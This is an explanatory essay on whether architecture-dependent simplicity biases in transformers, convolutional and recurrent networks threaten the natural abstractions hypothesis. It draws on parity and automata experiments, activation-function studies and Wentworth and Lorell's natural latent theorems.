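# Do architecture-specific simplicity biases undermine the natural abstractions hypothesis?

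## What is the natural abstractions hypothesis, and why might architecture threaten it?

The natural abstractions hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world has low-dimensional summaries (a few numbers that stand in for a great many), that a wide variety of minds will learn to use these summaries as concepts, and that ordinary human concepts are among them. John Wentworth, who works on aligning AI systems with human aims, set it out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. If he is right, an AI that works quite unlike a brain will still think of trees, cars and people in roughly human terms. That would make it easier to inspect, and easier to direct because people could state its goals in concepts it already has.

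One reason to doubt the hypothesis is that a neural network's architecture may affect which concepts it learns. The architecture is the network's fixed wiring, as distinct from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the data it learns from. Different architectures make different patterns easy to represent. If a network's concepts depend on what its architecture makes easy to represent, they come partly from the engineer's choices, not only from the world.

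### Temperature, and three claims about it

A litre of air holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A full mechanical description needs six numbers for each one, three for position and three for velocity. Yet to predict what the gas will do to its surroundings, an engineer needs little more than its temperature, pressure and volume.

Wentworth's explanation for this starts with balls bouncing around in a box without losing energy. Each collision magnifies whatever uncertainty there was about the balls' starting positions, and before long the starting arrangement is no help in predicting anything. Three quantities escape: the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. In a simple gas, temperature is just the average energy of motion per molecule, up to a constant factor, so it belongs to what survives. Wentworth sees the same thing in a gear, which contains a huge number of atoms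 but affects the rest of the gearbox only through its angle of rotation, and in a sled, whose speed on a slope depends on perhaps a dozen variables out of billions. In each case the information that matters "far away" from the system is tiny compared with the system. (Later theory replaces the loose phrase "far away" with an exact notion, the natural latent: a variable that makes parts of the world independent of one another and that an observer can work out from any one part.)

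Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system.
- **Convergence.** A wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.
- **Human-compatibility.** Those summaries are the concepts of everyday human thought and language.

For the gas, abstractability means that a short summary exists. Convergence means that a neural network, a human physicist and an alien engineer who all had to predict gases would each end up with a variable for temperature. Human-compatibility means that this variable is what people mean by "temperature". Abstractability could hold without convergence, because different learners could use different summaries that are all excellent. Architecture mainly affects convergence, but it also affects human-compatibility because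 the brain has its own architecture.

Convergence, as Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023) read it in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's programme, requires minds to draw on the same roughly discrete set of concepts. It does not require every mind to have every concept. Their example is someone who has never seen snow, who lacks the concept but will pick it up from a handful of examples. A gear has a rotation speed ω and a temperature T, and a learner could in principle track the mixture aω + bT for any a and b. Since a and b can vary smoothly, there is a continuum of such mixtures, and the hypothesis is that hardly any learner uses them.

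In the comments on the same post, Wentworth says it would not be enough for different systems to make the same predictions. The hypothesis concerns the structures that systems use internally, and two systems could agree in every output while working quite differently inside. He also does not extend it to every conceivable intelligence. Lang, Chan and Jenner report that his working answer is to limit it to "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", a class meant to include both evolved brains and neural networks, which training improves by many small adjustments. Whether the hypothesis is true remains open, and according to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, it exists in several formulations with different consequences.

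### Three ways to wire a network

A convolutional network slides a small filter, say 3 by 3 pixels, over an image and does the same calculation at every position. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) identifies two assumptions in this design: locality, since only neighbouring pixels combine, and translation invariance, since the same rule applies everywhere. Both suit photographs, where nearby pixels tend to vary together. The design is less suited to relating distant pixels. Each extra layer of 3-by-3 filters widens the region that affects a unit by only two pixels, so unless the network also shrinks the image on the way, it takes 50 layers before any unit can combine information from two pixels 100 apart.

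A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a memory, a fixed-length list of numbers. At each step it computes a new memory from the old one and the incoming item, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), using the same function f every time. The order of the input is therefore built into the computation. To use information from the start of a long text, the network has to keep it in memory through every later update.

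Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, rely on attention, which computes a score for every pair of positions in the input. Each position then gathers information mainly from the positions that score highest with it, so two words 900 places apart connect as directly as two neighbours. Attention takes more computation than convolution. A text of 1,000 words needs a million comparisons per layer, while a convolutional filter three words wide needs 3,000 steps. According to *Grid-to-Graph* (2021), computation grows with the square of the input's length for transformer layers and in proportion to it for convolution. Attention also makes assumptions, which vary between kinds of layer. Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2025), in *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms*, classify the common kinds by the relations that each one presupposes among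 its inputs.

Suppose a network must detect that two opposite corners of an image contain the same small pattern. Attention can compare the corners in one layer. A plain convolutional network needs dozens of layers before a single unit receives input from both corners, and a recurrent network that reads the image pixel by pixel has to hold the first corner in memory until it reaches the last. The regularity is the same in all three cases, but the layers and memory needed to detect it differ greatly.

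### Inductive bias and simplicity bias

Data alone never determine what a learner should conclude. The sequence 2, 4, 8 fits both the doubling rule, which gives 16 as the next number, and the rule n² − n + 2, which gives 14. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the same data. Every learner needs such a bias. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026), a philosophical study of universal prediction, describes it as the standard lesson of machine learning that every learning method has restrictive assumptions that bring success in some circumstances and failure in others. Architecture is one source of inductive bias, along with the training procedure, the size of the network and its starting weights.

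Neural networks seem to have an inductive bias towards simple functions, called simplicity bias. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) defines it as a tendency to favour simpler hypotheses even when more complex and possibly more robust ones fit the data equally well. The bias appears even before training. Sterkenburg discusses an experiment by Mingard and colleagues, who gave a fully connected network (every unit feeds every unit in the next layer) random weights and recorded which true-or-false function it computed. The probability of a function f followed 2^(−K̃(f)), where K̃ is a complexity score based on a standard compression algorithm, so a function that scored ten points higher was about a thousand times rarer. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats simplicity bias as a property of the whole learning setup, which spreads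 probability very unevenly over the possible functions.

Simplicity bias can differ between networks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites work in which changing the activation function, the small non-linear step inside each unit, was enough to alter the bias. The same paper attributes shortcut learning to simplicity bias. In shortcut learning, a network relies on an easy cue that happens to go with the right answer, such as the meadow behind a cow, and never learns to recognize the cow itself. A shortcut is still a concept, so simplicity bias can lead networks to concepts that people would not have chosen.

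### How many bits is a concept?

The standard way to compare the simplicity of two concepts is by description length, the number of bits it takes to state something in a given language. The shortest possible description length of x is its Kolmogorov complexity, K_V(x), which is the length of the shortest program in language V that outputs x. A string of a million ones has a short program, because a loop can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

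This looks hopelessly relative, since a different programming language gives different lengths. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal languages U and V (languages in which one can write every possible program),

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c depends on U and V but not on x. The proof is short. Write, in U, an interpreter for V, which is a program that reads V code and runs it. Put the interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x. Together they make a U program that outputs x, and c is the length of the interpreter. The same argument with the languages swapped gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c′.

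For very long objects this settles the matter, because a fixed constant becomes negligible as the length grows. But Sterkenburg warns that for a single object the constant is "not innocuous". Anyone who chooses the two languages after seeing the object can make its two complexities differ by as much as they like. This warning applies to concepts, since a concept is a single object and often a fairly short one.

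An invented example shows how little the theorem then guarantees. Suppose concept A takes 300 bits in language V and its rival B takes 340, so A is simpler by 40 bits. Suppose also that both constants are 1,000 bits, the length of a short interpreter. In language U, A may take 620 bits and B only 410, which makes B simpler by 210 bits. The theorem allows this because each concept's length changes by less than 1,000 bits. A learner that gives each hypothesis a starting probability of 2^(−length) would favour A by about a trillion to one if it worked in V, but would favour B by 2^210 to one if it worked in U.

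Call the number of bits by which B's description is longer than A's the gap. By the two inequalities, the gap in language U is at least the gap in V minus (c + c′). So A is certain to stay simpler in U only if the gap in V exceeds c + c′, which is 2,000 bits here, and the gap in V is only 40.

### Architecture as a language

A network's weights are like the text of a program, and its architecture is like the interpreter that determines what the text does. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) makes this precise for transformers that run the same layer in a loop with fixed-precision weights. It proves that the smallest total weight needed to compute a function f, in units of the smallest permitted weight, approaches K(f) / log₂ K(f) as K(f) grows, where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program for f. In this architecture, a small total weight therefore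 amounts to a short program. For example, a function with a complexity of a million bits would need about 50,000 minimal weights.

Musat expects the result to carry over to most looped architectures, provided they are universal. This suggests that such architectures agree asymptotically about what is simple, which would favor convergence, but it guarantees nothing for a concept of a few hundred bits. The theorem also concerns the best possible weights, which training may not find. And many ordinary networks are not universal, because their depth or memory is bounded. For these, the interpreter used to prove the invariance theorem may not exist, so even the constant c may not bound how much they disagree about what is simple.

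In a looser sense, every architecture is a language, universal or not. Any probability distribution gives a description length by the rule L(f) = −log₂ P(f), so likelier functions get shorter codes, and a function with probability 1/1,024 gets 10 bits. An architecture, together with its usual starting weights and training procedure, produces some functions more readily than others, so it has a distribution and therefore its own measure of description length. Sterkenburg concludes from this correspondence that every predictor has *some* simplicity bias, relative to *some* measure of length. We therefore learn little from the fact that both a transformer and a convolutional network have a simplicity bias. The natural abstractions hypothesis depends on whether their two measures rank the same concepts as simplest.

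### The argument that concepts follow architecture

The worry can now be set out in steps.

1. Different architectures rank the same concepts differently by simplicity.
2. Where several concepts fit the data, training settles on one that is simple for the architecture in question.
3. So networks with different architectures will come to use different concepts, even if they learn from the same data.
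4. The brain is one more architecture, and those of advanced AI systems differ from it.
5. So advanced AI systems may use alien concepts, meaning concepts that have no short translation into human ones.

Two architectures can rank concepts differently by simplicity and still learn the same ones. For their simplicity biases to lead them to different concepts, they must disagree about which of the concepts that fit the data is simplest. Even then, one architecture's concepts are not necessarily alien to the other. Fahrenheit and Celsius give different readings at every temperature except −40, but a simple formula converts between them.

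*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a moderate version of the worry. It compares shared concepts to the similar bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under the same physics of water. Squid hunt in the same water but look very different, because the shark's shape depends on having a spine. On this view, shared concepts are real and useful but "contingent and fragile under changes in architecture, training pressure, or optimization regime".

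The post's main case comes from image recognition. A standard classifier labels an apple correctly until someone adds a carefully chosen pattern of noise that a person barely notices, and then it confidently labels the apple a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the answers to agree. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. For example, to turn an elephant into a dinosaur, the attack coloured it green and added spikes. The post concludes that human-like visual concepts depend on some built-in insensitivity to scale. That seems right, but the fix changed the inputs and the training objective as well as anything that might count as architecture, so it is weak evidence about architecture.

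### The argument that the world leaves little choice

Defenders of the hypothesis can grant that architectures differ in what they make simple. Their reply goes as follows.

1. Every learner is far smaller than the world, so it has to throw most information away.
2. Noise and chaos destroy nearly all the information about a system before it reaches anything distant, and only the small remainder can help to predict distant things.
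3. A learner that must predict well in many situations has to keep that remainder, whatever its architecture.
4. The summaries that keep it form a small and roughly discrete set.
5. So, given enough data and enough pressure to predict well, different architectures will come to the same concepts.

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* gives an early form of this idea. It argues that a model with enough predictive power must contain human values somewhere, because humans are part of what it predicts, and that the type of model doesn't matter in principle. Even the post that stresses fragility predicts that animal brains, image networks and video compression software will commonly share the concept of bodies in space, because treating an apple as one object replaces about 10²⁵ quantities with a handful. A related conjecture, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that different models' internal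 representations grow more alike as the models become more capable.

The reply's strongest point is the quantity of data. If concept B predicts worse than A by a hundredth of a bit per observation, then after 200,000 observations B needs an extra 2,000 bits to encode the data, as much as c and c′ combined. With more data than that, A gives the shorter total description in both languages. Large models train on trillions of words, so an architecture's preference for one concept over another looks small by comparison.

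The hypothesis is weakest where it moves from information to concepts. Suppose one network stores the temperature and the rotation speed of a gear, and another stores their sum and their difference. Both hold the same information and predict equally well. Prediction alone gives no reason to prefer the first, so the hypothesis has to rely on the claim that usable summaries are discrete, which needs its own argument. Wentworth half concedes this in an early post, where he says that the main problem will be finding where in the model the values are. A commenter on his 2021 post similarly distinguished a "useful" abstraction hypothesis from a "unique" one, since there may be a manageable number of good ways to divide up a subject, including the human way, without there being only one.

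Limited capacity is also a problem for the hypothesis. Another commenter observed that when a summary is too large for a learner to hold in full, the learner has to drop some of what matters, and what it should drop depends on its purpose. Two learners with different purposes could then reasonably keep different parts of the same summary.

The arithmetic about data works only if B predicts worse than A. If they make the same predictions on all the training data, the difference per observation is zero, however many observations there are. The rules "double it" and "n² − n + 2" remain tied until the learner sees a fourth number. The learner's inductive bias, which depends partly on its architecture, breaks such ties. The disagreement between the two arguments is therefore about how common these ties are among the concepts that matter, once the data cover as much of the world as a modern model's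 training data do.

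## Do transformers, convolutional networks and recurrent networks find different things simple?

Transformers, convolutional networks and recurrent networks do find different things simple, and much of the reason is weight sharing, which means using the same weights in many places. For example, if a layer has to mark every vertical edge in a 224-by-224-pixel greyscale photograph, and each output unit has its own weight for every pixel, the layer needs about 2.5 billion weights. Limiting each unit to a 3-by-3 patch reduces that to about 450,000. A convolutional network slides a single filter across the whole image, so it has only nine weights to learn. However, this sharing makes "an edge, but only in the top left corner" harder to express than "an edge anywhere".

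However long the input is, a recurrent network needs only one copy of any rule of the form "combine what you have with the next item", such as keeping a running total. A transformer uses the same weights to compare every pair of positions, so it has to learn "find the earlier place where this word occurred and look at what came next" only once. But *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) points out that a standard transformer shares weights across positions but not across layers. To apply one update 100 times in succession, it needs 100 layers, each of which has to learn the update separately.

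### Parity, worked through

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The string 1 0 1 1 0 1 has four ones, so its parity is 0. Changing any single bit changes the parity, so a network must use every bit to compute it.

A recurrent network can solve this with one bit of memory, s, which starts at 0, and one rule:

s_t = (s_{t−1} + x_t) mod 2.

The memory flips when the input bit is 1 and otherwise stays the same. In the example, the memory takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the last value is the answer. The same rule works for inputs of any length.

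A transformer of fixed depth cannot go through the string like this once the string has many more bits than the network has layers, so it has to combine many positions at once. Its first layer could find the parity of each neighbouring pair (1, 0 and 1 in the example), the next layer could combine those results in pairs, and so on. This takes three layers for eight bits and 20 for a million.

Counting takes even fewer layers. If an attention layer gives every position the same score, it computes the average of the bits, here 4/6, and the network can recover the count, 4, because it also has access to the length. The small feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer then has to convert the count into the parity. One layer is therefore enough, up to some maximum length. But parity alternates between 0 and 1 as the count rises, so for strings of up to 100 bits the function changes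 direction about 100 times, and the feed-forward network must learn every turn from examples. With the usual activation functions, the learned function continues in a roughly straight line after the last turn, so a count larger than any in the training data gets an arbitrary answer.

### Counting ones or tracking parity

Liu and colleagues studied which solutions training finds, using 19 finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states that move from one state to another as they read symbols. (The parity rule is an automaton with two states.) They trained small transformers of one to 16 layers on random strings of 100 symbols. The networks saw at most a million of at least 2^100 possible strings, so they could not succeed by memorizing. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs scored above 99% on new strings of the same kind.

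Nearly all random strings of 100 fair bits have between 35 and 65 ones, and fewer than one in 10,000 has more than 70. When the researchers moved the proportion of ones in the test strings away from a half, the transformers' accuracy on parity fell, and it was lowest for counts that had been rare in training. It also dropped sharply on longer strings. We would expect these failures if the transformers were counting the ones. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps, stayed perfectly accurate on all these strings.

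If that is right, the two architectures fit the same training data almost perfectly with different latent variables. The recurrent network uses the parity of the ones so far, and the transformer uses the number of ones. The count determines the parity, but not vice versa. This is a small, clean example of a mismatch that should be rare under the natural abstractions hypothesis.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, made the comparison on a larger scale, with 20,910 models and 15 tasks. They trained the models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The scores below are the percentages of symbols that the best of ten random starts got right.

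| Task | Plain recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 50 |
| Do the first and last symbols match? | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 50 |
| Sort the symbols | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 20 |
| Reverse the string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 50 |

The transformer does little better than chance on parity, but it nearly solves the matching task, which takes a single comparison between distant positions. It also does much better than the plain recurrent network at sorting, where only the number of each symbol matters. None of the three can reverse long strings, but a recurrent network with an added stack (a memory that returns the most recently stored item first) scored 100 on that task.

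Delétang and colleagues also found that the memory states of a plain recurrent network that had learned parity fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the running parity and the last bit, so this network does track parity. They attribute the transformer's failures partly to its positional encodings, the numbers that mark each item's position, which take unfamiliar values beyond the training length. The transformer's parity score alone therefore doesn't prove that it was counting. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they varied the number of ones as well as the length.

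These were small networks that had to answer in one pass. Liu and colleagues got a transformer with a built-in preference for recent positions to generalize perfectly to longer strings by training it to write out the intermediate states one at a time. Each written state becomes input for the next step, which makes the transformer behave like a recurrent network. Current language models do something similar when they write out their reasoning, so a score of 52 does not mean that they cannot compute parity.

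### A solution that training misses

Perhaps the transformer counts because it has no good alternative. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) tested this with *ALTA*, a programming language whose programs compile into transformer weights. Their transformers use the same weights in every layer, much as recurrent networks use the same weights at every step. They wrote an ALTA program that passes the parity along the string, one position per layer, and the compiled transformer handles any length if it can run enough layers. So this kind of transformer can implement the step-by-step solution.

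Ordinary training did not find the step-by-step program. Shaw and colleagues trained several variants on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. Every variant handled some of the longer strings, but only those with no more ones than the training strings. A counting program would behave this way if it had learned the zigzag only up to the largest count in the training data. But when they trained the feed-forward part of the network on every intermediate step of the step-by-step program, it generalized to all the lengths they tested.

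The result also suggests that a program with fewer rules is not always simpler for a transformer. Reduced to what the training data require, the step-by-step program has 7 rules and the counting program has 31, yet the transformers behaved like the counting program, which needs only one layer. Shaw and colleagues saw something similar on SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. They wrote a program that solves all of it, using up to 512 layers, but trained transformers with up to 256 layers in each half generalized poorly. In both cases the bias seems to be towards shallow computations, though two tasks are limited evidence.

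Language models show a related pattern. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025, *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*) trained transformers, some from scratch and some pretrained on text, to work out where each of several objects ends up after a series of rearrangements. To see how the models did this, they trained small classifiers to read the current arrangement from the models' internal activity, and copied activity from one run into another to see when the answer changed.

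Li and colleagues found two mechanisms. In the first, halving, the model combines neighbouring rearrangements, then repeatedly combines the results, so 1,000 rearrangements need about ten layers. Its intermediate layers mostly hold the combined effect of a stretch of rearrangements, not where the objects are. The second mechanism starts by computing parity, which is whether an even or odd number of swaps would produce the final arrangement. For five objects, this cuts the 120 possible arrangements to 60, and a version of halving then picks out the right one. Models that used parity sometimes did much worse on long sequences. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step tracking, although transformers can in principle do it for sequences with no more steps than the model has layers.

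Chance largely determined which of the two mechanisms a model learned, though a preliminary training task that encouraged or discouraged the parity cue could steer the outcome. Architecture narrowed the options, since the recurrent network's natural method never appeared, but two copies of one architecture with the same training could still end up with different intermediate variables.

### What sets the strength of the bias

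Weight sharing affects which patterns are easy for a network to represent. The strength of a network's overall preference for simple functions depends on smaller components. This preference exists before any training, as Mingard and colleagues showed for true-or-false functions using networks with random weights. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) investigated which components produce it. They assigned random weights to networks with two inputs, plotted each resulting function as an image, and measured its complexity in several ways, including how much fine variation it had and how well it compressed.

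With the ReLU activation function, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero, practically every random network computed a simple function, even with extra depth or larger weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Layer normalization and residual connections, two standard parts of transformers, pushed networks towards simpler functions, while multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, pushed them towards more complex ones. Network width made no difference. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, but its random functions looked like white noise and it was useless in practice.

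They found the same effects in an untrained GPT-2, an early language model. Replacing its activation function with ReLU made its random output more compressible, while tanh and sine made it less so. The bias also affected what networks learned in training. In one task, a network had to add several integers and judge whether the remainder after division by M was small. A ReLU network managed this for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, where the answer alternates faster as the sum grows, it fitted the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activations solved all three after tuning. The zigzag in the parity problem corresponds to M = 2, where the answer alternates fastest.

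*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* later used data to choose the activation function. On image classification, a search starting from ReLU ended at a near copy of GeLU, a smoothed ReLU that engineers already use. Activations with a weaker simplicity bias closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, where a small change such as moving to the next day of the week can change the answer. On modular addition, networks with learned activations found the rule about ten times faster.

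Large image models differ in the same way. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. They measured simplicity bias by dividing how strongly a model reacts to gradual changes across an image by how strongly it reacts to fine detail. After further training on small photographs, a vision transformer scored 3.18 and two convolutional networks scored 1.59 and 0.57, so the transformer has the strongest simplicity bias by this measure. Whether it also attends to shape more than texture is a separate question, covered later. But the transformer's score is twice that of the nearer convolutional network, while the two convolutional networks, which differ mainly in depth, have scores that differ by a factor of about 2.8. How the input is divided can also matter. In *Understanding the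 Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, a transformer that read its input in blocks of 16 values largely missed fast oscillations that one reading single values could follow.

Labels such as "transformer" and "convolutional network" are too coarse to predict a network's simplicity bias, because activation function, normalization, depth and input format can each change that bias within one architecture family.

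### Swapping architectures between tasks

*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an architecture whose biases suit one task also suits another. The researchers first replace the fixed non-linear functions in a small transformer, in both the feed-forward layers and attention, with adjustable curves. They train the weights on one part of a dataset and the curves on a held-back part, commonly a fifth. Several networks with different random starts share the same curves, so that the curves don't fit only one set of weights. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the curves, discard the weights and train a new network from scratch, on the same task or a different one. The curves are now part of the architecture, so any gain on a new task comes from their inductive bias.

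They tested this on eight artificial tasks, including addition, checking brackets, modular arithmetic, finding an item in a list and copying a sequence. Training converged two to three times faster on addition and nested modular arithmetic. It also became reliable on some tasks where a standard transformer's success had depended on its random initialization. A standard transformer that learned to copy sequences of up to ten symbols failed completely on longer ones. A better positional encoding helped somewhat, and adding learned curves helped more but did not solve the problem.

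Few of these gains carried over to other tasks. Curves learned for addition helped with addition of reversed numbers, which is nearly the same task, but many other combinations did worse than a standard transformer. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, activations did transfer between 22 algorithmic tasks, and a single activation learned on all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy against 19.9% for ReLU. But each of those tasks applied one arithmetic operation to two numbers, whereas checking brackets and finding an item in a list have little in common.

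On English and computer code the result was the reverse. The gains were small, less than one percentage point of accuracy at most model sizes on simple children's stories, and somewhat larger for code than for English. Curves learned on one of the seven text and code datasets worked about as well on the others. On FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, learned curves lowered the prediction error (measured as loss) of the biggest model, which had 162 million weights, from 3.72 to 3.68. Removing the non-linearity from the feed-forward layers altogether raised the loss from 3.72 to 3.89, a change about four times as large as the improvement from the best curves the search found.

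A likely explanation is that each artificial task has a single exact rule, so a curve whose shape matches the rule has a large advantage. Ordinary text contains many kinds of regularity, so no one shape fits them all and the advantages average out. Shakespeare and Java therefore make similar demands on an architecture, while addition and bracket checking make different ones. This favours the natural abstractions hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about the world, which resembles ordinary text more than it resembles an artificial task with a single rule.

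This support is limited, though. Researchers developed today's transformers by trial and error on natural data, so a standard transformer is already tuned to text, and there may have been little left to gain. Teney and colleagues tested only transformers, and their models are tiny by current standards. Most importantly, they measured how well the networks predict, not which concepts they use. The best activation function for the children's stories looked like a short burst of a sine wave, nothing like GeLU, but performed almost the same, so similar accuracy doesn't show that two networks work in similar ways.

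### What can be expressed, what is learned and what is only learned faster

A few of the differences concern what an architecture can express at all. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size cannot track arbitrary rearrangements of five objects for sequences of every length, unless two classes of problems that most theorists believe to be different are the same. A recurrent network can do this with only 120 states. But a recurrent network with a fixed memory cannot reverse strings of every length, because it would have to store the whole string. These limits apply as inputs grow without bound, so they matter less in practice. A transformer can combine 1,000 rearrangements in ten layers by merging them in pairs, so a network of moderate depth is deep enough for most practical cases.

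On parity, by contrast, a transformer with shared layers can represent the step-by-step solution, but training settles on another that fits the data equally well. The same happens on SCAN. These cases threaten the hypothesis because each network learns a variable that its architecture makes easy, and a perfect training score does not reveal this. More data of the same kind does not help. If the training strings had more ones, the counting network would still count, and its mistakes would only move to higher counts.

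Most of the gains on addition and language are in training speed. On several of the artificial tasks, the standard transformer also eventually reached perfect accuracy, and on text the advantage of the learned activation functions was largest early in training and then shrank. Longer training removes differences like these, but a network whose training stops early may keep them. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* describes an experiment with images that combine a handwritten digit and a small photograph, either of which gives the right answer. A ReLU network relied on the digit alone and scored at chance, 10%, when only the photograph was informative. An activation function learned for the purpose moved the network towards the photograph, but with enough further training the network came to rely mainly on the digit.

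## Do the theorems about natural latents hold whatever the architecture?

Yes, because the theorems don't mention a learner's architecture. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world. If one agent explains the connection between the parts with a natural latent, the other's explanation must contain that latent too, however the other agent works inside. Architecture can still matter, because real networks may not meet the theorems' assumptions, and because a network can contain a latent in a form that is very hard to find.

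### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell start from a problem they associate with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine: two models can agree on every testable prediction and still have quite different internal structures. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the states of two separate regions of a gas. Both models give every combination of values the same probability. But Alice explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable Λ_A, Bob explains it with Λ_B, and the two latents may have nothing obvious in common.

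A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

The bias of a loaded die mediates between the first hundred rolls and the next hundred. The early rolls help predict the later ones only by providing evidence about the bias, so they don't help someone who already knows it.

A latent Λ is redundant if each part alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle, which a viewer can tell from any one of many small patches of a photograph. A natural latent both mediates and is redundant. The standard example is temperature, which meets both conditions at least approximately. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives the same temperature reading, and given that reading, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are independent.

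In real cases, the conditions nearly always hold only approximately, so the theory measures errors in bits. The mediation error is the information X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error is H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains when only one part is known.

### Mediator determines redund

Wentworth and Lorell call a redundant latent a "redund", and their first theorem is that a mediator determines every redund. Suppose that Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and that Λ′ is redundant, meaning it can be computed from either one alone. Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything computed from X₁ alone is independent of anything computed from X₂ alone. Since Λ′ can be computed both ways, it is independent of itself, which is possible only if it is constant given that value of Λ. (If Λ′ took two values with equal probability, two independent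 calculations of it would disagree half the time, but these always agree.) Each value of Λ therefore fixes the value of Λ′.

With errors, the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known is at most

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the mediation error of Λ and ε_red is the larger redundancy error of Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell try this on a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same again. The bias mediates exactly. The majority result is nearly redundant, because only a coin very close to fair is likely to give two batches that disagree, and the error averages 0.058 bits. So the coin's bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

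A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redund. Any two natural latents for the same parts determine each other.

### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

The "if" half is the theorem above, with Bob's latent as the mediator and Alice's as the redund. For the "only if" half, Bob may use X₁ as his latent. It mediates trivially, because someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too, which makes it a redund.

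Alice and Bob are idealized Bayesian agents, but the result also applies to neural networks. Suppose a network reads X₁ and outputs exactly the right probabilities for X₂. Everything the output takes from X₁ must pass through certain stages of the computation, such as a recurrent network's memory after it has read X₁, or the complete activity of one transformer layer. The activity at any such stage therefore mediates between X₁ and X₂, so it must determine every natural latent between them, whatever the architecture. The bound has no term for translating between languages, unlike the invariance theorem, which includes the constant c for this.

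The theorem also holds for the networks that learned parity in different ways. The parity is a natural latent between a string of bits and its parity label. The LSTM tracked the parity, and the transformer that seemed to be counting ones also held it, since the count determines the parity. But the theorem sets only a minimum on what Bob's latent contains, so it allows extra information such as the count. The transformer with this extra information used a rule that failed on unusual strings.

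### Two small cases

Let S, N₁ and N₂ be independent fair bits. Alice and Bob observe X₁ = (S, N₁) and X₂ = (S, N₂). The observations have only S in common, so S mediates. S is also redundant, because either observation alone determines it. Bob may prefer a different explanation, such as all of X₁, all three bits, or N₁ together with a bit R that is 1 exactly when S and N₁ differ. Each of these mediates and determines S. In the last case, neither N₁ nor R alone gives any information about S, but together they determine it.

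Now let X₁ and X₂ be single fair bits that agree 90% of the time. Alice takes X₁ as her latent and treats X₂ as a copy with a 10% error rate, and Bob does the reverse. Carol posits a hidden fair bit Z and treats both X₁ and X₂ as imperfect copies of it. If each copy is independently wrong with probability p, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.9 and p is about 5.3%.

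Alice, Bob and Carol make identical predictions, but their latents differ. Carol's Z leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, and Bob's X₂ leaves 0.47, out of a possible 1 bit.

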